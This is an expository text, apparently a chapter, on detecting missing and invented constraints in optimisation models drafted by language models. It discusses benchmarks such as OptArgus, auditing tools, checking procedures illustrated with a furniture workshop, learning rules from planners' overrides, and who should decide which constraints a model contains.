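A missing business rule can go unnoticed until prices change, just as the workshop model without a non-negativity limit gave the right income until cabinets went up in price. For example, the owner might have a contract to supply a dealer with two benches a week, which the model leaves out. At 500 euros a cabinet, the best plan is three benches and five cabinets with or without the contract. At 650 euros, the best plan in the model without the contract is one bench and six cabinets, which earns 4,200 euros but breaks the contract. In the correct model, the best plan is still three benches and five cabinets, which now earns 4,150 euros.

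Leaving out a constraint changes the best income only if every best plan for the looser model breaks that constraint. Comparing optimal values therefore tests for a missing constraint only at the best plans for one set of data. The comparison also misses an invented constraint if a best plan for the correct model satisfies it.

To find out whether a constraint matters, the modeller has to remove it and solve the model again. Checking only the constraints that the best plan meets exactly is unsafe when quantities must be whole. The workshop's best plan fills eight of the nine places, and a tenth place would not raise the income. But without the limit, the best plan becomes ten benches and one cabinet, which take 47 hours and earn 3,500 euros instead of 3,400.

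*OptArgus* measured how often a right value hides an error. Thirteen language models each worked on the same 484 textbook-style problems, and specialists in operations research reviewed all 6,292 results by hand, including the code. Of the 4,788 results with the right optimal value, 580 (12%) contained a structural error. The share differed greatly between language models, as this selection shows:

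| Language model | Right optimal value | Fully correct | Errors among results with the right value | Constraint errors among all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% | 33.7% |

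The last two are small models trained specifically for optimisation. SIRL (solver-informed reinforcement learning) had the highest share of correct values of all thirteen, but a fifth of those results contained an error. This fits the criticism that training on solver results can reward a model for reaching the right number with the wrong constraints.

The specialists found variable errors in 1,126 results, differences between the mathematics and the code in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. Some results had more than one kind of error. The labels do not distinguish missing constraints from invented ones. They also provide little information about operating policies, because the specialists kept only problems with clear descriptions. The researchers left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because those models would have made too few errors on problems this easy, so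 the error rates are probably too high for current models on similar problems. The researchers point out that the stronger models could still fail on harder problems.

### Comparing a model with a reference model

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, graded the parts of a model separately. For constraints they used two ratios:

```
precision = matching constraints / constraints the language model wrote
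recall    = matching constraints / constraints in the reference model
```

Comparing a finished model with a reference model can reveal missing constraints through lower recall and invented ones through lower precision. In one example about assigning aircraft to routes, a language model correctly wrote the constraints on aircraft availability and passenger demand, but omitted the limit on aircraft capacity and the requirement that each assignment be a yes-or-no decision. It also added a non-negativity constraint that the reference model did not have. Precision was therefore 2/3 and recall 2/4, yet the optimal value was correct.

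In the example, the extra constraint was harmless because a yes-or-no variable can never be negative, but it lowered precision as much as an invented limit would have. Low precision is therefore a reason to check the extra constraints, but it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong.

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two small language models on four problems with six prompts, for a total of 72 runs. According to their results tables, 53 runs reached the right optimal value, but 12 of those lacked at least one constraint from the reference model. Several of the missing constraints were non-negativity limits in a diet problem. In another diet run, GPT-5 included only 40% of the constraints according to the table, but this figure is uncertain. Refai and Ahmed write that GPT-5 consistently included all the constraints on that problem, but also that it reproduced them only partly in that run.

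They also measured how far the matching constraints differed numerically from the reference, and concluded that this difference is the best predictor of a wrong optimal value, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation is probably this high mostly because of a single run, whose answer was off by 160 times the correct value. No other recorded answer was off by more than the correct value. Four problems are also too few to rank the causes of failure.

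#### Errors in the answer keys

Both ratios assume that the reference model is right. In *SAC-Opt*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of the field and warn that the widely used collections contain "substantial annotation noise". They used the survey's cleaned versions instead. The specialists who checked problems for OptiMind also had to correct some of the answers.

*OptArgus* had six specialists check problems from five collections. They kept a problem only if its description was clear, its reference answer was correct, and they could confirm a complete model and working code. Of the 484 problems they kept, 229 came from MAMO's easy set and ten from IndustryOR. They could reject a problem for being ambiguous as well as for having a wrong answer, so these numbers are not error rates.

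A faulty answer key can also penalise a language model for supplying a constraint that the problem's author forgot. If the key for a staffing problem omits a legal rest period, an optimisation model that includes it gets a different optimal value and lower precision. Someone choosing a language model by its benchmark scores might then prefer one that leaves such constraints out.

### Automatic auditors

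OptArgus looks for disagreements between the description, the mathematical model and the code, without needing a reference model. A coordinating agent selects which of four specialised agents to run, one each for the objective, variables, constraints and code. A final stage removes duplicate and weakly supported findings, which may leave none to report.

The agents work from a list of 83 types of error, 31 of which concern constraints. Three of these describe limits that people tend to leave unstated:

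| Type of error | Example from the list |
|---|---|
| Missing default business rule | An airline crew's duty ends at an airport far from its base |
| Missing necessary object | The plan loads an order without assigning it a loading bay |
| Missing limit on permitted actions | A warehouse vehicle takes a shortcut where there is no track |

The list has a type for an invented term in the objective but none for an invented constraint. The closest entries are a constraint that is too strong, a preference turned into a hard constraint, and an invented grouping, such as dividing customers into regions that are not in the data. An auditor using this list may therefore be better prepared to find missing constraints than invented ones.

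The researchers compared OptArgus with a single prompt that contained the same list. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Test | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Reported no error in a correct model (484 models) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Listed the right group of errors first (1,266 planted errors) | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Listed the exact type first (same errors) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 score for detecting errors in real output (6,292 results) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

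The F1 score combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the auditor reports, and a perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor that flagged every result would score 0.498, because 2,084 of the 6,292 results contained an error. The single prompt scored barely higher than that. OptArgus did clearly better, but it was still far from good enough to certify a model.

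The planted errors are a limited test for constraints. Only 257 of the 1,266 cases involved constraints, and 13 of the 31 constraint types had no test case. When the researchers switched both auditors to Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus still raised fewer false alarms, but the two were equally good at finding the exact type of error.

#### When the auditor assumes too much

The single prompt raised a false alarm on just over half of the correct optimisation models, and OptArgus did so on about one in seven. An auditor is a language model, and it can mistake a convention from textbook problems for a requirement. If it also repairs whatever it reports, it may add an invented constraint to a correct model.

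OptArgus has instructions meant to prevent false findings. For example, its final stage should discard a complaint that a model allows fractional quantities if the problem looks like blending or continuous allocation and nothing strongly suggests whole units. When the final stage was removed, the average number of false findings per correct model rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

Missing default business rules are the riskiest category. One example in the list of errors is the rule that a vehicle must return to its depot. For a courier who goes home from the last stop, that rule would be an invented constraint, and an auditor cannot tell from the brief whether the courier does this. The auditor should therefore ask the owner and leave the model unchanged until she answers.

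### A checking procedure

The following checks work without a reference model or an automatic auditor, though an auditor's findings can help with the first two. Each check can miss errors that another catches.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every constraint to a source, and every source to a constraint | Constraints without support; stated limits that the model omits | Misread sources; limits nobody mentioned |
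| Translate the model back into plain language | Misreadings, such as "exactly" for "at most" | Limits nobody mentioned |
| Try extreme data and extreme plans | Missing limits that do not affect today's plan | Errors that the reader does not recognise as strange |
| Remove each doubtful constraint and solve again | Invented constraints that cost money | Missing constraints |
| Show the plan to someone who would carry it out | Local facts | Invented constraints; laws and contracts that this person does not know |

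Suppose the workshop's language model asked fewer follow-up questions than it should have and produced this:

```
maximise    300x + 500y
subject to  4x + 7y ≤ 47    (hours)    brief
            x + y ≤ 7       (room)     brief; two benches in reserve
            y ≤ 4           (sales)    owner: never sold more than four
            y ≤ 3           (clamps)   owner: clamps for three at a time
            y ≤ x           (balance)  no source
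            x, y ≥ 0 and whole         what the quantities are
```

The best plan is to make four benches and three cabinets, which earns 2,700 euros. The joiner could easily carry it out, and nothing about it looks wrong.

#### Trace every constraint

The right-hand column gives the source of each constraint, which can be a sentence in the brief, an answer from the owner, a clause of a law, or the nature of the quantity. The requirement to make at least as many benches as cabinets has no source, so it is doubtful.

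The modeller should also go through the sources and look for the constraint that each one led to. If the room limit were still 9 instead of 7, for example, the model would be missing the owner's answer about the reserve benches. The specialists who certified the reference models in *OptArgus* checked in both directions, confirming that each model could be traced to the text and covered every firm requirement.

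The tracing has to continue into the code. A missing loop is a common mistake in the list of errors. For example, the mathematics may limit each factory's output in every month, while the code applies the limit in only one. The written formulation is then correct, but the solver doesn't receive the limits for the other months.

The clamps constraint passes this check because the owner did mention the clamps. Tracing a constraint to its source doesn't show that the modeller understood the source.

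#### Translate the model back into plain language

For this check, a person or a second language model that has not seen the brief writes each constraint as a sentence. Anyone who has seen the brief may repeat what the constraint was supposed to mean. The owner then reads, "You can make at most three cabinets a week because of the clamps." She replies that a cabinet spends only one day in the clamps, so the constraint has to be removed.

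Zhang, Kang and colleagues automated this comparison in their system, SAC-Opt. A language model extracts a list of constraints from the description and writes code for each one. A language model then describes the code in words, and the system compares the two descriptions using either another language model or a numerical measure of sentence similarity. Where they differ, the system rewrites only that part of the code and checks again. According to the paper's abstract, this raised average accuracy by 7.7% across seven collections and by 21.9% on one of them, ComplexLP.

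The method is suited to catching errors such as an upper limit coded as a lower limit, which a solver would accept. It cannot find a limit missing from the description, because the extracted list has no entry for it. If the language model misreads the description when making the list, code that matches the wrong list will still pass. The owner should therefore read the sentences herself, even if an automatic comparison finds no differences.

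#### Try extreme data and extreme plans

One way to look for missing limits is to replace the objective temporarily. The modeller asks the solver for the largest and smallest number of benches that the model allows, and then does the same for cabinets. With the clamps constraint gone, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Benches | 0 | 7 |
| Cabinets | 0 | 3 |

A range that is too wide points to a missing constraint, and one that is too narrow points to an invented one. The owner knows she can sell four cabinets, so a maximum of three leads her to the invented balance constraint. When she sees that the model allows a week without benches, she remembers the dealer's contract for two. The current plan already includes four benches, so comparing incomes would not have revealed the omission. She may also doubt that she could sell seven benches.

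Changing the data can also reveal missing or invented constraints. The modeller can double a price, cut the hours or set demand to zero, preferably after writing down how the solution should change. In the earlier examples, a higher cabinet price exposed the missing non-negativity limit, and a 35-hour week exposed the requirement to make exactly nine items.

An infeasible result can be correct. With the dealer's contract in the model, a week with no working hours is infeasible because the workshop cannot supply two benches during a holiday. The owner then has to find out whether the contract allows her to deliver late.

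#### Remove doubtful constraints and solve again

If the modeller now removes the balance constraint, the best plan becomes three benches and four cabinets, and the owner's weekly income rises by 200 euros, from 2,700 to 2,900.

The increase shows the owner what the rule costs her, but it doesn't prove that the rule was invented, since removing the limit on working hours could increase income too. If she wants at least as many benches as cabinets because the benches bring people into her showroom, she may decide that this is worth 200 euros a week. The rule then becomes an operating policy attributed to her.

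Removing one constraint at a time can be misleading. In the original draft, the clamps and balance constraints both held the plan at three cabinets:

| Removed from the draft | Best plan | Income (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 benches, 3 cabinets | 2,700 |
| Clamps | 4 benches, 3 cabinets | 2,700 |
| Balance | 4 benches, 3 cabinets | 2,700 |
| Both | 3 benches, 4 cabinets | 2,900 |

Removing one of two doubtful constraints may not change the income if the other still imposes the same limit. A modeller who tested them separately would then conclude that neither mattered, so it is better to remove all the doubtful constraints together first. If the income changes, the modeller can put them back one by one to see which are responsible. Even if it does not change, a constraint without a source should not stay in the model unless somebody confirms it, because it may start to matter when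 prices or hours change.

#### Show the plan to someone who would carry it out

The joiner should check the model's plan as a week's work rather than as algebra. Suppose he works ten hours a day from Monday to Thursday and seven on Friday, and the plan is to build three benches and four cabinets. He points out that the person who hangs the cabinet doors is away on Fridays, so all four cabinets have to be ready for her by Thursday. The cabinets take 28 hours, which leaves her enough time if he builds them before the benches. The quantities stay the same, but the plan must now specify the order of work, which the weekly model cannot express.

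It helps to ask the reviewer what would go wrong on each day, because it is easy to just say yes to "Does this look all right?" The reviewer should also see a busy week and an unusual one, since a local limit may not affect an ordinary week.

This check comes last because an invented constraint can hide a missing one. The first draft would have shown the joiner a plan with only three cabinets, or 21 hours of work, and he might never have thought about Friday. Whenever a correction changes the plan, he needs to see the new plan.

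## Learning missing constraints from planners' corrections

The joiner who reviewed the workshop's plan explained what was wrong with it. Planners in larger firms often change the recommended plan without explaining why. Each change is an override, and a firm that keeps both versions of every plan has some evidence of the constraints missing from its optimisation model. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian forestry company whose planners spent one to two hours a day adjusting lorry routes to fit informal conventions.

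Overrides may also contain knowledge that planners could not put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o read conversations between maths tutors and pupils and wrote down how expert teachers respond to mistakes. Novice tutors who read these instructions came closer to the experts' scores than novices who read an account based on interviews with experts. This supports Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. However, a hard constraint has to hold in every plan, which is a stricter requirement than helping tutors on average.

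### What a correction reveals

Bouscary and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a manufacturer that produces x motors and assembles y machines. Each machine needs a motor, but the model omits this:

```
maximise    2x + 5y
subject to  2x + 3y ≤ 10    (production)
            x + y ≤ 4       (handling)
            x, y ≥ 0 and whole
```

The best plan is (0, 3), three machines and no motors, which scores 15. The planner changes it to (2, 2), which scores 14. This shows that (2, 2) is possible and that the planner has some reason to give up a point.

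The correction does not reveal the planner's reason. Apart from (0, 3), no plan that the model allows scores more than 14, so any rule that forbids (0, 3) and permits (2, 2) explains the correction. Both the true rule, x ≥ y, and a limit of two machines do this. The objective could also be wrong. If a motor were worth 4 instead of 2, (2, 2) would score 18 and be the best plan without any new constraint. Statisticians call this non-identifiability: the data fit more than one explanation.

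Corrections from days with different capacities rule out some of the explanations. The table shows the best plan under each one:

| Explanation | Production 10, handling 4 | Production 20, handling 8 | Production 10, handling 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | (0, 3) | (1, 6) | (0, 3) |
| At most two machines | (2, 2) | (6, 2) | (2, 2) |
| At least two motors | (2, 2) | (2, 5) | (2, 2) |
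| Use all the handling capacity | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | No plan |
| A motor is worth 4 | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (5, 0) |
| At least as many motors as machines | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |

If the planner chooses (4, 4) on the second day and (2, 2) on the third, the last explanation is the only one in the table that fits all three days. But y ≤ x + 1 also fits, and it would be the correct rule if the firm started each day with one spare motor. To choose between the two rules, someone has to know what a machine is made of and what is in the storeroom.

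An override also doesn't show which kind of constraint is missing. Suppose the workshop's owner changes a plan of three benches and five cabinets to three benches and four cabinets. She might do this because buyers take at most four cabinets and two reserve benches take up space, but a 40-hour limit in a collective agreement could also explain the change.

### How TACIT looks for the missing rule

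TACIT, a system by Bouscary and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest what a planner's correction might mean and a solver to test the suggestions. For each past case, it receives the data, the model's plan and the planner's plan. It assumes that the planner's plan is best under the true rules, and that the planner departs from the model's plan only for a strictly better one.

The program first deletes every constraint that any of the planner's plans violates. It then runs up to five rounds of two searches, one starting from the numbers and the other from the meaning of the problem.

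#### From numbers to a rule

The first search looks for cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that all the planner's plans satisfy and at least one of the model's plans violates. A solver picks the coefficients that maximise

```
share of the model's plans ruled out − ρ × number of non-zero coefficients
```

With a large ρ the solver finds simple cuts, and the program gradually lowers ρ to find more complicated ones. If two cuts score the same, the solver chooses the one that the model's plans violate by more. In the motor example, with coefficients between −1 and 1, it would choose x ≥ y, which (0, 3) violates by 3. A limit of two machines, written as 0.5y ≤ 1, is just as simple, but (0, 3) violates it by only 0.5. The solver's choice is correct here only by coincidence, because it would have chosen x ≥ y even if the real constraint had been a limit of two machines.

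A language model then simplifies each cut and tries to generalise it. In one staffing problem, the solver found the cut 0.5a + 0.5b ≤ 0.5, where a and b record whether employees 3 and 5 work on day 7. The language model turned this into a rule that the two never work together on any day, which was exactly the missing constraint. The solver's cuts on their own had failed on every new case.

#### From a rule to numbers

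Some missing rules need variables that the optimisation model doesn't have. For these, the language model uses up to 16 pairs of plans to write a template, a constraint with blanks for the numbers. A solver fills in the blanks so that the planner's plans all remain feasible and the optimisation model's plans violate the constraint as much as possible.

Suppose the template for the motor example is x ≥ ky, meaning that each machine needs k motors. The planner's (2, 2) requires k to be at most 1, and (0, 3) violates the constraint by 3k, so the solver sets k to 1. In a transport problem from Bouscary and colleagues' tests, the language model proposed that goods travel in batches of a fixed but unspecified size, and the solver correctly set the size to two.

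This method sets the tightest limit consistent with the planner's past plans. If the workshop's owner has always reduced plans for five or six cabinets to three or four, the method will set the maximum at four, even if a fifth would sometimes sell.

#### Scoring the candidates

The program scores every candidate model, both as it stands and after adjusting the weights in its objective. For a maximisation problem with positive values, the calculation is

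```
gap(plan) = (best value − value of plan) / best value
            or 1 if the model forbids the plan
```

A candidate separates a case if the gap of the planner's plan is at most a small tolerance Δ and the gap of the model's original plan is larger by at least δ. If the planner did not change the plan, only the first condition applies. The separation loss is the share of cases that the candidate fails to separate.

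In the original motor model, (0, 3) has a gap of 0 and (2, 2) has a gap of 1/15, or 6.7%, so the model doesn't separate the case and the loss is 1. Adding x ≥ y forbids (0, 3) and makes the gap of (2, 2) zero, which reduces the loss to 0. A limit of two machines does the same. The loss therefore shows whether a rule explains the corrections, but it can't distinguish between two rules that explain them equally well. The choice between them depends on which rules the language model proposes.

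### How often TACIT recovered the right model

Bouscary and colleagues built 38 scenarios from nine classes of problem, including staffing, vehicle routing and choosing where to open facilities. Each scenario has a faulty model and a correct one, which a solver used to generate the planner's plans. Every method received 128 past cases, at least half of them with a correction, and then had to solve 256 new ones. The researchers ran each method five times per scenario and counted a run as a recovery only if all 256 plans were feasible and within 1% of the best value.

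| Language model | Average recovery, language model alone | Average recovery, TACIT | Recovered at least once in five runs, language model alone | Recovered at least once in five runs, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | 64.2% | 60.5% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 55.3% | 36.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 45.3% | 31.6% | 63.2% |

The headline figure of 78.9% counts scenarios that only one of the five runs got right. A firm would have to identify the successful run, perhaps by testing each one on corrections it had set aside, so 64.2% is the safer guide.

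With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the repaired optimisation model fitted every past correction in 57.4% of runs but worked on all the new cases in only 45.3%. At least 12% of runs therefore produced a model that fitted every past correction but failed on at least one new case. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the two shares were 66.3% and 64.2%, which suggests that a stronger language model is better at choosing a sensible rule from several that fit the corrections.

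More data did not solve the problem either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's recovery rate rose from 36.3% with 32 cases to 45.8% with 64, but was 43.2% with 256. Combining the language model with the solver helped most. Templates led to recovery in 21.1% of runs when the language model guessed the numbers and in 41.1% when the solver filled them in.

The next table shows which types of error were easy or hard for TACIT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each percentage is the share of new cases in which the plan was feasible and within 1% of the best value. Many scenarios contain more than one type of error.

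| Error in the original model | Scenarios | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or range of a variable | 2 | 1% | 100% |
| Missing rule about particular people or places | 10 | 20% | 72% |
| Constraint that should not be there | 5 | 17% | 68% |
| Missing general rule | 15 | 11% | 47% |
| Missing variable | 10 | 18% | 44% |
| Missing term in the objective | 6 | 22% | 43% |

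Kimi-K2.6 did better on two of the hard types, with 69% for general rules and 74% for missing variables.

The simulated planners were ideal. They always followed the hidden rule, and no lorry ever broke down. Bouscary and colleagues also tested planners whose plans were up to 5% worse than the best, and recovery with DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 45.3% to 40.5%. Even those planners never broke a rule or followed an outdated one.

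### Earlier ways of learning from decisions

Researchers used inverse optimisation long before language models. It assumes that an observed decision was the best one and looks for the numbers that would make it so. In the motor example, it could give a motor a value between 2.5 and 5. That would explain the planner's first correction, but the firm would still have no rule that machines need motors.

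A newer approach predicts how the planner would change each decision. Hewitt and Frejinger (2020) used linear regression for this, and Bayani and colleagues (2024) used decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no conditions. The optimisation model then pays a penalty for departing from the prediction:

```
minimise  cost + λ × total difference between the plan and the prediction
```

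If λ is zero, the planner's corrections have no effect on the model. In Bouscary and colleagues' tests, neither method recovered any scenario. When they raised the penalty weight from 1 to 256, the regression method's share of feasible plans rose from 51% to 62%, but its share of plans within 1% of the best value fell from 13% to 1%. The method pulled every plan towards a typical one. Bouscary and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, but they also proved that no method that only rules out plans can fix certain errors.

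The proof can be illustrated with an ice-cream van that can move one street left, stay put or move one street right. Moving uses fuel, but the model leaves out that cost. The best move is left on some busy days and right on others, while on a quiet day the van should stay put. A fixed rule that bans certain moves must therefore allow both directions. On a quiet day, moving and staying then score the same in the model, so the only repair is to add the fuel cost.

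Abdellaoui and colleagues got better results from this approach with real log transport data from a forestry company that has about 110 lorries, more than 900 forest sites and 50 mills. They trained a regression model, a decision tree and a neural network that accounts for how the routes connect. For each trip, the solver used the prediction with the highest confidence.

The researchers used artificial corrections because the planners didn't always log their changes, and those changes mixed regular conventions with responses to breakdowns and closed roads. They asked the planners which conventions they applied most often, wrote down five, and had a solver adjust past plans to fit. These conventions included some mills taking no deliveries after a certain time and certain lorries being unable to visit a particular site.

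Every method obeyed all five conventions in every test week, but a large enough penalty guarantees this, as the researchers acknowledge. The extra cost is a more informative comparison. The combined method's plans cost 1.64% more than plans made with full knowledge of the conventions, the decision tree's 1.82% more and the regression's 2.44% more. These methods may have done better here than in Bouscary and colleagues' tests because most of the conventions ban particular trips or times, and the same places come up week after week. The company's planners approved the plans, but a pilot was still in preparation, so nobody has measured how much of their one to two hours a day the system would save.

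### What delivery drivers know

The largest public record of this kind comes from a 2021 competition run by Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Amazon released 6,112 delivery routes, averaging 148 stops each, and the order in which drivers had made the stops. Competitors had to predict the order an experienced driver would choose on new routes.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) won the top prize of $100,000 with the method described in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. They compared 1,107 of the drivers' best-rated routes with the fastest possible ones and found that the drivers' routes took 12.9% longer, or about 23 minutes. They took this as a sign that the drivers' routes met constraints that travel time doesn't capture. They then looked for patterns in the routes, added them to the model as constraints, and searched for a fast route that broke as few of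 them as possible.

Other teams learned the drivers' habits by zone, each with a few stops, because single addresses rarely recur. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) and *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) both take this approach. Wu and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Web Services, learned which zone tends to follow which and used a conventional solver to order the stops within each zone. Their score was comparable to those of the top three teams. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) applies inverse optimisation to the same data.

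It is unclear whose knowledge these methods learned. Cook and colleagues point out that the drivers started from routes that Amazon's software had proposed. A pattern in the order of zones could therefore come from the driver's experience, the way the warehouse loaded the van, or the software. If it came from the software, a company that learned it as a constraint would be copying its own old program.

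The competition also rewarded routes for resembling the drivers' routes, whether or not those were good. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that this leaves out a route's total cost, one of the industry's main concerns. Some of the 23 minutes may allow safer parking, and some may be wasted.

### A deployed system at Microsoft

Microsoft has used managers' overrides to improve a model in daily operation, although people rather than an algorithm learned from them. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) describes software that recommends where to put each new rack of servers. A rack stays where it is installed, so a poor choice can leave electrical capacity that no later rack can use. The data centre manager can accept or reject each recommendation, and the software records both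 the suggested and the final position.

After a pilot in 13 data centres, the team added a form on which managers gave their reason for rejecting a recommendation. They could choose from options such as requirements from engineering groups, power balance between devices and space that was already reserved, or write their own reason. The team used the answers to revise the model. Between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, the share of rejections due to engineering requirements fell from over 40% to under 20%. Acceptance of the recommendations rose from 35% in April 2023 to over 60% in July. Some of that increase probably came from managers getting used to the software, and the team also extended it to a new type of data centre in June.

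Data centres that accepted more of the recommendations tended to waste less capacity. Across 49 centres, Baxi and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation instead of none would have reduced the growth in unusable power over 11 months by about three percentage points. They could not run an experiment, so the centres that accepted more recommendations may also have differed in other ways.

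The stated reasons were essential. By the end of the period, most rejections were unrelated to missing constraints and came mainly from software bugs and faulty data, such as rows that the database wrongly listed as free. A program given only the two positions could have learned a rule against using those rows, when the correct repair was to fix the database. Three of the Microsoft researchers later worked on TACIT, which receives no reasons.

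### When a habit should not become a rule

A rule can correctly describe what planners do and still be a bad constraint, because they may be following a preference rather than a limit. A modeller who finds a pattern in the overrides should first count how often it was tested. Suppose that in six of twenty weeks the workshop's model recommends more than four cabinets, and the owner cuts the number to four each time. Only those six weeks are evidence of a limit. If she merely prefers four and acts on that preference 80% of the time, the chance that she would make the cut in all six weeks is 0.8⁶, or 26%. It would take 14 such weeks to bring the chance below 5%.

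A planner may also follow a rule consistently long after the reason for it has gone. Suppose a mill that used to close at three now stays open until six, but the planner still moves every late delivery to the morning. Once the model contains this rule, it stops recommending late deliveries, so the planner has nothing to correct and the record never shows that the rule is obsolete. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest retraining their system every week on recent plans, but this helps only if the planner's behaviour has changed. It would be safer to give each learned rule a review date and occasionally show the planner the best plan without that rule.

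Favouritism is harder to spot because a biased rule can produce exactly the same corrections as a legitimate one. TACIT's rule that employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day could exist because they share the only van, because they have quarrelled, or because the planner is keeping the better-paid days for a friend. One test is to ask the planner to state the rule without naming anyone. For example, "Two people who need the same van can't work on the same day" would still apply if other people took over those jobs. If the planner can't do this, the rule should be examined more closely before it goes into the model.

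Breaches of the law are the most serious case, and TACIT's first step makes them worse by deleting any limit that a past plan violates. For example, the haulage firm's driver may drive for ten hours on only two days a week. If the planner once scheduled three ten-hour days in a week, the program would delete the limit of two, and the model could then schedule 50 hours in five days instead of 47. A later round might add a limit of three, the tightest that past plans satisfy, but it could never restore the limit of two, because the program rejects any rule that a past plan breaks.

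Deleting constraints is reasonable when the original model may contain invented ones, as in five of Bouscary and colleagues' scenarios. But a firm should lock every constraint that has a legal or physical source before any learning starts. It should also set aside overrides that break a locked constraint for someone to examine. The long day may have been unlawful, or it may have fallen under the exception for getting a driver home, but neither would justify changing the model.

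Bouscary and colleagues consider it an advantage that TACIT never asks the planner questions. But when the planner is available, one question can reveal more than many further corrections. After the first override in the motor example, the modeller could ask whether two motors and five machines would work on the day with more capacity. The planner might reply that five machines need five motors, unless there are some in the storeroom. That answer would rule out most of the competing explanations and show that the model also needs the opening stock of motors. The modeller could then take the proposed rule, along with the planner's reason and the supporting corrections, to whoever has the authority to adopt it.

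## Who should decide which unstated constraints go into the model

In the furniture workshop, the owner clearly has the authority to adopt a rule, because the owner wrote the brief, sets the policies and bears the losses from mistakes. In a larger firm, these roles usually fall to different people. A planner writes the brief, a director sets the policies, a lawyer knows which rules apply, and the drivers or customers affected by the plan may never hear of the model. Any of them could supply a missing constraint, and they may disagree about whether it belongs in the model.

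### The candidates

The language model's first draft includes or omits each unstated constraint before anyone can object. This works well for limits with only one sensible answer. No manager needs to approve a rule that production can't be negative, and a developer who has seen thousands of failed models knows more about common omissions than any one client does. But the firm gets defaults it didn't choose from a developer who isn't accountable for the resulting plan. OptiMUS tends to assume whole numbers and one of OptiMind's hints does the opposite, but neither team knows whether a given customer sells cabinets, which come in whole units, or glue, which doesn't have to.

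The person who wrote the brief knows what the plan is for and is already in the conversation, so asking them takes little effort. But they may not have the authority to decide every constraint. A warehouse planner, for example, might tell the language model that customers will wait a week for late orders, when only the sales director can make that decision.

The argument for letting an optimisation specialist decide is that the specialist understands the model. Wasserkrug and colleagues hold that the decision-maker stays responsible for the decision, but they accept that a manager without training can't be expected to check the model. Such a manager would be responsible for constraints they can't read. The researchers propose that a specialist review the model when the stakes are high, and that in very high-risk cases the specialist, not the manager, work with the language model. A specialist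 can explain what a constraint does and how much worse it makes the best solution, but has no special insight into how much a firm should value its customers' goodwill.

A compliance officer has no stake in the plan's income and can refuse to weigh the law against profit. But compliance officers are also cautious, because they get the blame for a breach and no credit for a better plan. Suppose the haulage firm's officer caps driving at eight hours a day to be safe. The five-day maximum falls from 47 hours to 40, though no law requires the lower limit. The safety margin may be wise, but it is an operating policy, so the director should decide whether it is worth the lost hours.

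Managers are the natural choice to decide most constraints, because they can change the policies and have to answer for the results. But their accounts leave out costs that fall on other people. If a new rota makes a cashier pay for an extra hour of childcare, the firm's objective function doesn't include that cost.

A cashier would notice at once if a shift schedule broke an unstated constraint, and this is the best argument for giving a say to the people whose work or service the plan governs. However, these people may want incompatible things, and those who already have the best shifts have good reason to resist any change.

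### Problem structuring and boundary judgements

Operations researchers have long studied how analysts and the people concerned agree on what the problem is before anyone models it. They call this problem structuring, and it includes cases where participants see the problem differently. A paper by She and colleagues briefly reviews that literature, but its aim is to recover the problem the user intended from a single flawed description.

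This assumes there is one intended problem. In an exploratory experiment, She and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 one, two or three flawed descriptions of the same problem, and it solved more problems correctly when it had more than one. All the descriptions came from one correct original, so information missing from one could appear in another. If a nurse, a ward manager and a finance director each described the same rota, the language model might find three different problems, and reading the descriptions carefully would not show which one to solve.

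In 1983, the Swiss planning theorist Werner Ulrich developed a method for such cases called critical systems heuristics. His paper *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* starts from what he calls boundary judgements, which determine which facts and values count as relevant. Any proposal is partial in two senses, because it covers only part of the situation and serves some people better than others. A model that omits an unstated constraint can be partial in both senses. Leaving out the cashier's childcare, for example, simplifies the model and favours the firm.

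Ulrich's method consists of twelve questions in four groups, about motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. Users ask each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be. One question is who can change the measure of success, and another is which conditions the decision-maker cannot control. The first nine questions concern people involved in designing the system, and the last three concern those affected by it but not involved (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020, *Critical Systems Heuristics*).

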